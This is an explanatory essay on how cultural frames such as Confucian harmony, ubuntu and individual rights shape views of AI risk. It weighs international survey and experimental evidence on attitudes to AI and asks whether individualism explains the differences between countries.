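# Harmony, individual rights and AI risk: how cultures frame the dangers of AI, and what this means for global principles

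## What is a risk frame, and what do "harmony" and "individual rights" mean?

Governments, companies and international bodies have published many sets of principles for artificial intelligence (AI), which state the values that its development and use should respect and usually have no legal force. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021), a comparison of Chinese and European AI ethics, cites an inventory of 160 such documents. Many of them use the same words, such as fairness, privacy and safety, but the people who write and read them may not agree on what has gone wrong when an AI system does harm. Some describe a harm as a wrong to a person whose claim someone else ignored. Others describe it as damage to relationships or to social order. Commentators often associate the language of individual rights with the West and the language of harmony with East Asia, and use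 this difference to explain disagreements about AI. The evidence may or may not support that explanation, and testing it requires distinguishing some concepts that public debate tends to confuse.

### Perception, category and frame

Risk perception is how likely and how serious people judge a danger to be, whatever its measured size. A poll that asks how worried people are about AI measures risk perception. A harm category is a type of damage, such as loss of privacy, that a survey, law or safety policy lists separately. Different lists contain different categories. *FLAMES* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a Chinese-language test of how well chatbots respect human values, with fairness, safety, morality, legality and data protection as its five main headings. The morality heading covers several traditional Chinese values, including harmony. A tester whose list omits harmony may have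 no category for a reply that causes a family quarrel but is legal and insults nobody.

A risk frame is the way someone describes a danger, including what it threatens, whom it wrongs and who should act. The idea comes from research on news and political communication. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces Robert Entman's definition of framing, which is to pick out some aspects of a situation and make them prominent so as to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. Entman (1993) located frames in the sender, the text, the receiver and the culture. The public may therefore read a ministry's text through a different frame from the one the ministry used to write it.

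Two people can share a risk perception and a harm category but frame the risk differently. Two parents, for example, may be equally alarmed by the same software and tick the same box on a complaint form, but disagree about who has been wronged.

### An invented example: the attention score

Suppose a school authority puts cameras in its classrooms, and software gives every pupil an attention score from 0 to 100 each minute. The teacher sees the scores on a screen during the lesson. Parents receive a weekly average, with their child's rank in the class.

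A critic who thinks in terms of individual rights sees thirty separate wrongs in a class of thirty. The system takes intimate data from each pupil without freely given consent, and recording that data is wrong even if the score never does any damage. The critic looks mostly for technical and documentary evidence of what the cameras store and for how long, who can open the files, what the consent form told families, and what happened to those who declined. The remedies are also individual, so each pupil should be able to refuse, to see and erase the record, and to dispute a score, with a court or data protection authority to enforce these rights.

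Someone who thinks in terms of relationships starts with how people treat one another. Pupils learn to look attentive whether or not they are, and they turn on classmates who lower the average. A teacher who used to notice that a child was tired, and ask why, now has a number to act on. Parents read the report on Friday, and dinner that night is tense. On this view, the harm falls on the class and the families together, and much of it would not show up in any one child's file. To establish it, an investigator would sit in on lessons and ask pupils, teachers and parents how far they trust one another, before and after the cameras arrived, ideally with a similar school for comparison. Deleting the data repairs little of this harm. People have to mend it together, which means that the school drops the ranking, meets the parents, apologises and lets teachers use their own judgment again.

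The two complaints differ in more than wording, because a change in the facts can weaken one without weakening the other. If every family signed a fully informed consent form, the privacy complaint would lose much of its force, though not all of it, since children cannot consent as adults do and parents may feel pressured. The complaint about trust would be just as strong. If the cameras instead ran in secret and nobody ever found out, the school would have breached every pupil's privacy, even though relations in the class might not change at all.

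Both critics can still support a ban on scoring pupils' attention, but they would probably disagree about the exceptions. The rights critic might allow voluntary scoring for a pupil who wants help with concentration. The critic concerned with relationships might oppose that because it splits the class into the scored and the unscored, but might accept scoring that the class had agreed on together and could stop together. The rights critic would then defend a pupil whom the others had outvoted.

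Either critic in the example could live anywhere. A parent in Lyon may worry about classroom trust, and a parent in Chengdu may worry about consent.

### Individualism and collectivism as measurements

Psychologists who compare cultures use a standard scale for how far people put their own goals ahead of their group's. The best-known version comes from the Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede, who built it from surveys of IBM employees in 1967 and 1973. *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) quotes his definition, in which the scale runs from societies with loose ties, where people look after themselves and their immediate family, to societies where people belong from birth to strong in-groups that protect them in exchange for loyalty. *The 6D model of national culture*, on Hofstede's website, compares people in an individualist society to atoms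 flying around in a gas and people in a collectivist one to atoms fixed in a crystal. It also warns that individualism does not mean egoism.

The survey questions were about what employees wanted from a job. Answers that favoured time for personal life, freedom in how to do the work and a sense of personal accomplishment counted towards individualism. Answers that favoured training, good physical conditions and full use of one's skills counted towards collectivism. On the resulting scale of roughly 0 to 100, the United States scored 91, according to a table that the exchange organisation AFS-USA hosts. A similar table at the University of North Carolina gives India 48, Japan 46 and China 20.

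The World Values Survey, which has polled nationally representative samples since 1981, looks at moral and social attitudes. Its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places countries on two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and tracks the role of religious doctrine. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and indicates how independent of kinship obligations people are in planning their lives. This second dimension comes closest to Hofstede's scale. *Individualism–Collectivism* (Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues, 2025) uses the World Values Survey and its European sister study to build a direct index for 102 countries and territories. The index combines personal freedom versus conformity, tolerance of differences versus exclusion, and equality versus discrimination. In the scores that Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies has published from it, the United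 States has 62, Japan 60, China 49, India 39 and Nigeria 32. The United States and Japan are only 2 points apart here, compared with 45 in Hofstede's table, and critics attribute the older gap largely to an ageing and unrepresentative sample.

Both the old and new scores describe countries, not individuals. Hofstede insisted that "Cultures are not king-size individuals," a line Komisarof and Akaliyski quote. Inferring how a person thinks from a pattern found between countries is known as the ecological fallacy. We therefore can't use either of China's scores to predict what the parent in Chengdu will say about the cameras.

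### Independent and interdependent selves

*Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991) starts instead with persons, and describes two models that people may hold of what a self is. People with an independent self understand their own behaviour mainly through their own thoughts, feelings and abilities, which they see as much the same across situations. People with an interdependent self understand their behaviour through what others in a relationship think, feel and do. They have opinions and talents too, but treat them as secondary and see the ability to hold them in check as a sign of maturity.

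In one of their examples, they wrote that American parents whose children won't eat like to mention starving children in Ethiopia and tell their own to appreciate being so lucky and so different. Japanese parents are more likely to point to someone else's feelings, saying that the farmer who grew the rice will feel bad if it goes to waste.

Markus and Kitayama offered this as a contrast between general tendencies, and expected individuals to vary within every culture. They thought the American model might best fit white, middle-class men of Western European descent, and that some views of the self might fit neither type. Later researchers have applied the theory less cautiously. *Beyond the 'east–west' dichotomy* (2016) argues that they have relied too heavily on comparisons of North Americans with East Asians, and that the usual questionnaires often fail to find the predicted differences.

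Markus and several colleagues at Stanford have since applied the theory to AI. Stanford HAI's *How Culture Shapes What People Want from AI* (2024) describes how they showed 348 people one of six imagined applications, such as a system that manages well-being or helps run a home, and asked what the ideal version would be like. Chinese participants thought it less important than European Americans did to control the AI, and more important to feel connected with it. They still wanted some control on average. African American participants were like European Americans in wanting control and came between the two groups in wanting connection. The samples were small and the description of AI was deliberately broad. The questions were also about ideals, so the results are about what people hope for from AI and only indirectly about what they fear.

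### Harmony in the Confucian sources

The Chinese word for harmony, *he*, predates Confucius (551–479 BCE). Li (2008), in *The Philosophy of Harmony in Classical Confucianism*, traces it through classical texts that repeatedly use soup and music as images of harmony. The minister Yan Zi compared harmony to making soup from water, vinegar, salt, plum, fish and meat, where the cook makes up for what is lacking and reduces what is too strong. A soup with only one ingredient would not be harmonious, nor would a tune with only one note.

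Confucius applied the image to character. In *Analects* 13.23 the morally refined person "harmonizes but does not seek sameness", and the petty person does the reverse. On Li's reading, this means respecting different opinions and being able to work with people who hold them. Harmony depends on tension between different elements, so it is not perfect agreement. It requires conscious and persistent effort, and it rules out monopoly and hegemony. It also doesn't mean going along with whatever others want. In the third century BCE, the philosopher Xunzi described harmonising with others in wickedness as fawning. The ideal applies at every scale, from a person's body and mind to the family, the state and the cosmos.

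In the classical texts, however, people have unequal roles in this harmony, with sons meant to be filial and wives deferential. Li concedes that Confucianism inherited a bias against women and that marriage today needs to be an equal partnership. The word "harmony" has also acquired other meanings. Huang and colleagues define it for their test of chatbots as including balance and common ground amid diversity, but also minimal intervention and letting things evolve naturally. The last two ideas are closer to Daoism than to the effortful harmony Li describes.

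In *Soup, Harmony, and Disagreement* (2020), the philosopher David Wong argues that harmony and the freedom to think differently can support each other, though conflict between them always remains possible. In *The Moral Beauty of Harmony in Music, Soup, Society, and State* (2025), he proposes accommodation as a value in its own right, so that disagreement can be part of harmony without destroying it. This is one philosopher's constructive reading, and a government that praises harmony need not share it. Still, someone who opposes the school cameras in the name of harmony has good textual grounds for objecting to software that holds thirty different children to a single standard of attentiveness.

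### Ubuntu and human rights

Ubuntu is a southern African ethical idea, usually summed up by the Zulu and Xhosa proverb "a person is a person through other persons." Being a person in this sense is partly an achievement. People become more fully human by being generous and caring towards others, and someone who humiliates another diminishes themselves as well as the victim. Confucian writers tend to start from particular roles, such as parent and child or ruler and minister, whereas advocates of ubuntu more often appeal to a humanity that all people share. In the school, they might say that a ranking which shames the slowest child also diminishes the rest of the class.

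An individual right is a claim that one person holds and others must honour even when the group would gain by ignoring it. Human rights are claims that every person holds against states and others, set out in international law since the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Besides the privacy and free speech that debates about AI usually bring to mind, the Declaration includes rights to social security, work and education, and an article on duties to the community. Two treaties of 1966, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights, gave most of this legal force, and both open with the right of peoples to self-determination. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights of 1981 adds a right of peoples to development and duties that individuals owe to family and society.

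"Human rights" is therefore a wider term than "individual rights", and it contrasts less sharply with harmony or ubuntu. A human rights lawyer could object to the attention score as bad for education without mentioning privacy. Rights and ubuntu can support the same ruling. When South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down the death penalty in 1995, it relied on the constitutional ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading punishment, and several judges also drew on ubuntu.

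### Opinion, official texts and traditions

Claims about "what the Chinese think" or "the European view" of AI can rest on public opinion, official texts or philosophical traditions. Surveys and interviews are evidence of public opinion. Laws, strategies and published principles show what a government or committee was willing to endorse, often after bargaining and with foreign readers in mind. Scholarship on the *Analects* or on Kant can show what interpreters have argued a tradition holds, though they disagree with one another.

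Classical texts, government slogans and the way people talk about AI are different kinds of evidence, and one cannot substitute for another. The Chinese government has promoted the slogan of a "harmonious society", which RSIS (2018) says seems to draw on the *Analects*. The resemblance does not mean that official policy applies Confucius faithfully, and some critics see the slogan as a cover for silencing dissent. It also does not show whether people in China describe the dangers of AI in terms of harmony.

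Fung and Etienne connect all three kinds of evidence. They trace China's AI principles to Confucian ideas of virtuous authority and Europe's to the Enlightenment, and they link each set to public attitudes. Their account of Japan shows that these connections can be weak. Japan shares much of China's Buddhist and Confucian heritage, but recent history seems to have mattered more. Trust in government is low there, particularly since the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, and the memory of the atomic bombs still affects attitudes to technology.

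Their claim about privacy has a similar gap. They say Chinese citizens readily accept the state's full access to personal data, citing the high trust in government recorded in surveys and a Confucian respect for the heads of state and family. But a person may trust a government in general and still object to its reading their messages. To find out whether people in China accept this access, someone would have to ask them in conditions where they felt free to answer.

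## How do worries about AI differ between countries?

In a survey from the spring of 2026, 83% of respondents in China said that AI products made them excited, compared with 26% in Canada. Parts of the evidence suggest an enthusiastic East and an anxious West, but several countries don't fit this pattern, and the ranking changes with the question that pollsters ask.

### Excitement and nervousness

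The figures for China and Canada come from the AI Monitor, a yearly survey by the polling company Ipsos (2026), which interviewed 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April. Respondents say whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence" make them excited and, separately, whether such products make them nervous, so they can agree with both.

The share of people excited about AI in India (79%), Thailand (77%) and South Korea (74%) is close to that in China. It is much lower in Japan (47%), Germany (37%) and the United States (33%). The order for nervousness is quite different. In Canada and Australia 67% of people are nervous, and in the United States 64%, but India (63%) and Thailand (61%) have similar shares. Fewer people are nervous in Germany (41%), China and South Korea (both 40%) and Japan (31%). Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of people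 in Britain are nervous and 29% are excited, compared with an average of 50% nervous across the 32 countries.

Germany and China are thus one point apart on nervousness, while Germany and Britain are 21 points apart. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* identifies the English-speaking countries, a narrower group than "the West", as the most consistently uneasy. It names the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain, and adds that the 2025 survey showed the same thing.

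People can be both excited and nervous about AI, or neither. In India, the percentages who agreed with each statement add up to 142, so at least 42% of respondents must have agreed with both. In Thailand, the minimum is 38%. In Japan and Germany, the percentages add up to only 78, so at least 22% in each country agreed with neither. Subtracting nervousness from excitement would hide these differences, since India, Thailand and Japan would each score plus 16.

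Excitement and nervousness about AI can also rise together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI, uses the 2025 Ipsos survey and finds that the two "do not align closely" across countries. Between 2024 and 2025, nervousness in India rose by 14 percentage points, the sharpest rise in the survey, while excitement there rose by 2 points. Over the same year, the worldwide share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59%, and nervousness also rose, to 52%.

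The high scores may be misleading. Ipsos reaches most of its respondents online, and Stanford HAI warns, about a different online survey, that such samples can include too many young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. People in some countries are also more likely to agree with any statement a pollster gives them, which would raise both reported excitement and reported nervousness. This tendency could explain part of the pattern in India and Thailand, but probably not India's 14-point jump in a single year, unless the sample also changed.

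The statement about nervousness is also a rough measure of risk perception. It refers to products and services, so someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe but likes their translation app may not know how to answer. The answers don't show how respondents frame the risks either, so a nervous Canadian and a nervous Indian may have quite different dangers in mind.

### One question instead of two

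*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a 25-country survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Interviewers asked 28,333 adults outside the United States whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. They conducted these interviews between January and April 2025, by telephone in most of the richer countries and face to face in most of the others. Americans answered the same question in June. The median shares across the 25 countries were 34% mainly concerned, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% mainly excited.

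The table sets these answers beside those from the AI Monitor. The survey by Poushter and colleagues did not include China or Thailand.

| Country | Ipsos, 2026: excited | Ipsos, 2026: nervous | Poushter and colleagues, 2025: mainly concerned | Equally concerned and excited | Mainly excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83% | 40% | – | – | – |
| India | 79% | 63% | 19% | 39% | 16% |
| Thailand | 77% | 61% | – | – | – |
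| South Korea | 74% | 40% | 16% | 61% | 22% |
| Japan | 47% | 31% | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| Germany | 37% | 41% | 29% | 53% | 17% |
| United States | 33% | 64% | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Canada | 26% | 67% | 45% | 45% | 9% |

In both surveys, Americans and Canadians look worried, and Germans and Japanese look fairly calm. The United States is among the most worried countries in the 2025 survey, along with Italy (50% mainly concerned), Australia (49%), Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%). These countries have little in common culturally.

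India's results are harder to interpret. Only 19% of Indians were mainly concerned, but about a quarter gave no answer, and fewer than half had heard or read even a little about AI. The face-to-face interviews evidently reached many people who had no settled view, and the 79% excitement in the AI Monitor may reflect a better-connected part of the population. The middle answer is also ambiguous, because it fits both people who are thrilled and frightened and people who feel a little of each. South Korea has the largest middle group, at 61%, and we can't tell from this single question how strongly its members feel.

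Wording may also explain why two large polls published five days apart in September 2026 seem to disagree. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), written for the polling company Gallup, reports that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, though Western ones express a lot of worry. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults have positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37. Pew's newer survey also covers 37 countries, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes growing concern in some places and particularly widespread concern in high-income countries. In Pew's 2025 survey, people who were mainly excited outnumbered those who were mainly concerned in just two of 25 countries, Israel and South Korea. People seem gloomier about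 AI when asked to weigh concern against excitement than when asked about positive and negative feelings. The polls also cover different sets of countries. Headlines about what "the world" thinks of AI should include the question people were asked.

National figures also hide large differences within countries. In Greece, 59% of adults aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI in 2025, compared with 18% of those under 35. That 41-point gap is wider than the 34-point gap between the most and least concerned countries in the survey. Poushter and colleagues found older adults more concerned than younger ones in 18 of the 25 countries, and women more concerned than men in several. In the AI Monitor, under-35s are the age group most likely to be excited (56%) and the most likely to be nervous (52%). Young people may therefore worry as much as their parents do, but also be more excited about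 AI.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

How much people worry about AI depends partly on whether they think someone competent is in charge. Poushter and colleagues asked people how much they trusted China, the United States, the European Union (EU) and their own country to regulate AI. The median share with at least some trust was 55% for their own country, 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

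Individual countries varied widely around these medians. Trust in China to regulate AI was lowest in Japan, at 7%, and was only 21% in South Korea, compared with 79% in Nigeria, 64% in Indonesia, 61% in Kenya and 57% in South Africa. The low figures in Japan and South Korea suggest that a shared Confucian heritage does not produce trust in a regulator. People can also trust both China and the United States, which was trusted by 79% of Nigerians and 62% of Kenyans. People with a good opinion of a foreign power were more likely to trust it on AI, so these answers probably reflect general goodwill as much as any judgment of Chinese, American or European rules.

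| Public | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| South Korea | 55% | 53% | 58% | 21% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |

The median for China also depends on which countries are surveyed. The 2025 survey included ten European countries and only four in Asia. For the 2026 survey, Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people between February and June. *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) names Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, none of which was in the 2025 survey, among the places where people trust China more than the United States or the EU to regulate AI responsibly. Other polling suggests that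 people separate trust from respect for technical ability. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) describes a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Most respondents thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but China still trailed on trust.

How much people say they trust their own authorities also depends on how the question is worded. Stanford HAI reports from the 2025 Ipsos data that only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, with 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia. When Poushter and colleagues asked about trust in "their country" to regulate AI effectively, 44% of Americans expressed some, and the shares in Argentina, Brazil and Italy were lower. Americans may think better of their country than of their government.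 Trust also varied by party, with 54% of Republicans and people leaning Republican expressing trust, compared with 36% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic.

### What Claude users told an AI interviewer

Polls with fixed answers can't show what people would have brought up themselves. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic, the American company behind the chatbot Claude, invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports answers from 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. Claude asked them what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, and later whether AI could develop in ways contrary to that vision or to what they valued. It then labeled each transcript with all the types of concern it found there and rated the person's overall attitude to AI on a seven-point scale.

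Of the interviewees, 67% were positive about AI overall, and no country fell below 60%. The share who were not positive ranged from 24% in sub-Saharan Africa and 26% in Latin America and the Caribbean to 36% in Western Europe. The share was 34.5% in both East Asia and North America, whereas in the AI Monitor, people in China and South Korea are more than twice as excited as people in the United States. In sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of interviewees had no concerns, compared with 8% in North America.

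Concerns varied by region, but unreliable answers, the economy and the loss of human autonomy ranked at or near the top almost everywhere.

- In North America 18% of interviewees, and in Oceania 19%, brought up gaps in how anyone governs AI, compared with 15% worldwide.
- Surveillance and privacy stood out in Western Europe, where 17% mentioned them.
- In East Asia only 12% mentioned governance and 7% surveillance, the lowest shares of any region. More people there feared that their own thinking would decline (18%) or that life and creative work would lose meaning (13%).

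Anthropic's summary is that people in the West worry about who owns and controls AI, while people in East Asia worry about what using it does to a person. The most distinctive East Asian worries here are about an individual's mind and purpose, which counts against the expectation that East Asians describe the dangers of AI mainly as damage to social order. But Anthropic chose the harm categories, and categories can hide how people frame their own concerns. East Asians were the most likely to want AI to help them become financially independent (15%), which sounds individualistic, but Anthropic's researchers found in the interviews that people often tied this wish to duties towards their family. One Korean user wanted money to support their parents in retirement.

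All of these people were active Claude users who had volunteered to be interviewed, so the figures can't represent national populations. They leave out people who have never used a chatbot or refuse to. Users in every region have already decided that AI is worth their time, which may be why the regional differences are so small. The sample is also uneven, with about 23,000 North Americans and 15,000 Western Europeans but only about 2,000 people from sub-Saharan Africa and fewer than a thousand from Central Asia. Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China, so the 10,000 East Asians come largely from elsewhere in the region. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers, because people described their hopes first and then what might spoil them. The model that sorted the answers, which were in 70 languages, may have detected indirectly worded worries less reliably than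 blunt ones.

The interviews are better evidence of the range of people's worries than of national averages. They show which worries people raise when they aren't choosing from a list, and that one person often has both hopes and fears about the same thing. People who valued emotional support from AI, for instance, were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

### Choosing between ways to regulate

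Surveys of how people feel about AI don't show what they want done about it. If a pollster asks whether AI should be safe, nearly everyone will agree, and many of the same people will also agree that it should advance quickly. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, therefore made respondents choose between these goals. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults, at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with quotas for age, gender and education.

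The study used a conjoint experiment, in which people compare whole packages instead of judging one feature at a time. The eight possible packages were imaginary proposals for regulating AI, which differed in their aim (safety or innovation), regulator (government or the technology companies themselves) and scope (national or international rules). Respondents saw two at a time, chose one, and rated both on a scale from 1 to 7. They did this for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading a balanced account of the benefits and risks of each.

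Suppose a woman in Delhi chooses national government rules that put safety first over international government rules that put innovation first. We can't tell from that choice alone whether she wanted safety or national rules. But the features vary at random over thousands of such choices, so proposals that put safety first include national rules about as often as proposals that put innovation first. The researchers can then count how often people chose a proposal when it put safety first. If they did so 50% of the time, safety made no difference on average.

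Across all seven countries, people chose packages with safety roughly 56% of the time and packages with innovation 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were much weaker, at around 3 points each, but countries differed more on these than the small averages suggest.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or companies | National or international rules |
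|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

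Chinese respondents were the only ones to prefer national rules, while respondents in five of the other countries preferred international ones. Americans had no clear preference, which puts them closer to the Chinese than the British or Germans are. Lundgren and Tallberg compare these differences with research on trade and environmental politics, where public preferences reflect a country's competitive position. The differences matter for any attempt at global principles, but a preference for national rules can go with some support for international ones, since even the less popular options were rated above the midpoint of the scale in the pooled results.

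Lundgren and Tallberg write that people in all seven countries put safety ahead of innovation, but in China the difference was not statistically significant. If Chinese respondents had no preference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 times in 100, and researchers normally require fewer than 5. The experiment therefore gives weak evidence that the Chinese public leans towards safety, and no good evidence that it is indifferent. On a separate question about whether AI requires regulation, agreement was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India.

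The countries group differently on each issue, and none of the groupings follows a division between East and West. Chinese, German, British and American respondents all preferred government to company control. Indians agreed with Germans on international rules but were as undecided as South Africans about who should regulate AI.

The experiment also has limits. The proposals were imaginary, and "international" could suggest a United Nations treaty to one person and rules made in Washington to another. Some Chinese respondents may have thought it prudent to choose government and national control, although choosing between packages reveals less about a person's views than answering a direct question about the state. The results still show that official policy can be a poor guide to public opinion. American respondents chose safety and government authority, although their government has emphasised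 innovation and leadership by companies.

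## Does individualism or collectivism explain the differences?

A common explanation is that people in individualist societies see AI as a threat to their privacy and autonomy, while people in collectivist societies are more willing to welcome it for the good of the group. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, give this as one reason to expect Germans to be more critical of AI than Chinese people. If this explanation is right, worry about AI should rise with a country's individualism.

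Some evidence suggests that it does. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) classified 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries during the two months after its launch in November 2022. Users in countries with higher individualism scores were more negative about ChatGPT. However, Twitter users are an unusual group, and China blocks the site. Rauchfleisch and colleagues had also predicted the opposite result, because they expected individualistic societies to be more open to innovation.

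If researchers can derive both enthusiasm and alarm from the same trait, a correlation doesn't explain much by itself. We also need to know how individualism would produce worry, and whether the people who worry are the individualists. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, but tests so far have found much less evidence for individualism than the common explanation would require.

### Wanting control or connection

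One proposed explanation is whether people see themselves as independent or interdependent. People who see themselves as independent tend to treat their surroundings as something to act on, so they would probably want AI to stay under their control. Those who see themselves as interdependent expect their surroundings to act on them too, so they would probably be more comfortable with an AI that has some influence of its own. Xiao Ge, Hazel Markus and colleagues tested this in the study that Stanford HAI described. Chinese participants cared less than European Americans about controlling AI and more about connecting with it.

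They first checked the assumption about the self in a pilot study of 373 other people. Participants saw pictures of a person and an environment, with arrows of different sizes running between them, and picked the picture closest to their ideal. On a scale from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment), European Americans averaged 4.5, African Americans 4.2 and Chinese participants 3.6. The Chinese average was clearly lower, but answers within each group differed by more than the gap between the group averages.

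Some of the differences over AI in the main study were very large. Given a choice between two descriptions of an ideal AI, 82% of Chinese participants wanted one with feelings and emotions, compared with 44% of African Americans and 24% of European Americans. For an AI with autonomy, the figures were 76%, 48% and 28%. The groups were closer on how important it is for people to control what AI does, the question most relevant to worry. European Americans averaged 4.2 out of 5 and Chinese participants 3.7, and group membership accounted for only about 5% of the variation between individuals. The differences remained when the researchers allowed for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI.

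However, the researchers did not measure the model of the self in the people who answered the questions about AI, so any other difference between the three groups could be responsible. To show that the model of the self explains the difference, they would have to put both sets of questions to the same people and see whether, within each group, those with the more interdependent ideal also want more connection. Wanting control is also different from being afraid, since someone who thinks control is essential and is confident that engineers have it may not worry about AI at all.

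### Which qualities a job needs

Dong, Conway and colleagues (2024), in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, propose that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the human qualities the job needs. They surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists.

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a person should be in jobs such as doctor and judge. They then watched a one-minute video about AI, rated how much of each quality AI could have at its full potential, and said how afraid they were of AI in each job. For each job, the researchers counted the qualities on which AI's potential was at least as high as the requirement, giving a score from 0 to 8. For example, if someone thinks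 a doctor's intelligence should be 80 and AI's could reach 95, intelligence adds one to the score, but sincerity adds nothing if the doctor's should be 90 and AI's could reach only 60.

Each additional match went with about one point less fear on the 100-point scale. Matches explained only 0.4% of the variation in individual answers, but 40% of the variation in the averages for each occupation in each country. Averaging cancels out much of the variation between individuals, so a weak tendency can look strong. The 40% also partly reflects the jobs themselves, since AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries and AI journalists were among the least feared in 17. When the researchers allowed for general differences between occupations, the figure fell to about 15%. In China, Japan and Turkey, the three countries with the least fear, the expected relationship didn't appear.

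Culture can still be part of this explanation, because countries disagree about which qualities a job needs and how far AI could have them. But individualism does not seem to be the part that matters. Dong and colleagues compared fear with Hofstede's individualism scores and found no significant correlation for any of the six occupations. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, which have little in common on Hofstede's scale. With only 20 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could have missed a moderate one but would probably have found a strong one.

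### Family as a cushion

Research on financial choices suggests a different mechanism, in which collectivism makes risks smaller. Hsee and Weber (1999), in *Cross-National Differences in Risk Preference and Lay Predictions*, asked students in Chicago and Shanghai to choose between a sure sum, such as $400, and a coin flip for $2,000 or nothing. Both groups predicted that Americans would take more risks, but the Chinese students took more. Hsee and Weber's explanation, which they called the cushion hypothesis, was that relatives and close friends in a collectivist society are more likely to help someone who loses money, so a loss does less damage.

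Hsee and Weber tested this explanation on 131 students in Ohio and Shanghai. Financial help from others should encourage people to take risks with investments, but it can't rescue a badly received essay or make a useless medicine work. As predicted, the Chinese students took more risk than the Americans only with investments. They could ask an average of 6.5 people for financial help, compared with 3.4 for the Americans, while both groups had about the same number of people to turn to for emotional support. When Hsee and Weber accounted for the number of possible lenders, the difference in risk-taking between the nationalities shrank and was no longer significant.

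Weber and Hsee (1998), in *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception*, separate how risky people think an option is from how much they dislike risk. In their model, what someone will pay for an investment is

price = expected return − *b* × perceived risk

where *b* is the person's dislike of risk. They asked 283 students in four countries to price 12 investments and rate how risky each was from 0 to 100. Americans gave an average rating of 52, Germans and Poles 47, and Chinese students 42. Dislike of risk did not differ significantly between the countries. The Chinese students offered higher prices mainly because the same investments seemed less risky to them. The order of the countries fits the cushion hypothesis, with the most individualist seeing the most risk, but four countries would fall into any given order by chance one time in 24.

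Neither study included questions about AI, but the hypothesis can be applied to it. Relatives can support someone whose job AI has taken, so a worker with a large and helpful family has less to fear from automation. They can't undo a wrongful decision by an AI judge or make leaked medical records private again. Family support also fails if AI puts the whole family out of work at once. If the hypothesis is right, people in collectivist societies should be calmer about some economic harms from AI, but not about the rest. A survey about AI in general would miss this difference.

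### Everyday risks in 142 countries

A much larger dataset points the other way. Wu and Zhong (2025), in *Individualism-Collectivism and Risk Perception Around the World*, used the World Risk Poll, which surveyed about 150,000 people in 142 countries on how likely they thought various everyday risks were and what experience they had of them. After controlling for personal experience, Wu and Zhong found that people in more individualistic countries perceived less risk. The control matters because someone who has lived through a flood has good reason to expect another, and some countries have more floods.

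Countries also differ in their hospitals, roads and police, so Wu and Zhong looked at first- and second-generation immigrants, who share the institutions of the country they live in but have different cultural backgrounds. Those with more individualistic backgrounds again perceived less risk, though the pattern was weaker. It was also weaker when the researchers replaced individualism scores with a measure of how tightly kinship bound people together in the past.

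These results conflict with the common claim that individualists see more danger in AI than collectivists do, since individualists see less danger in daily life. AI could be a special case if individualists feel confident about risks they manage themselves, such as driving, but threatened by a machine that decides for them. That explanation needs its own evidence and can't rest on a general tendency of individualists to be cautious.

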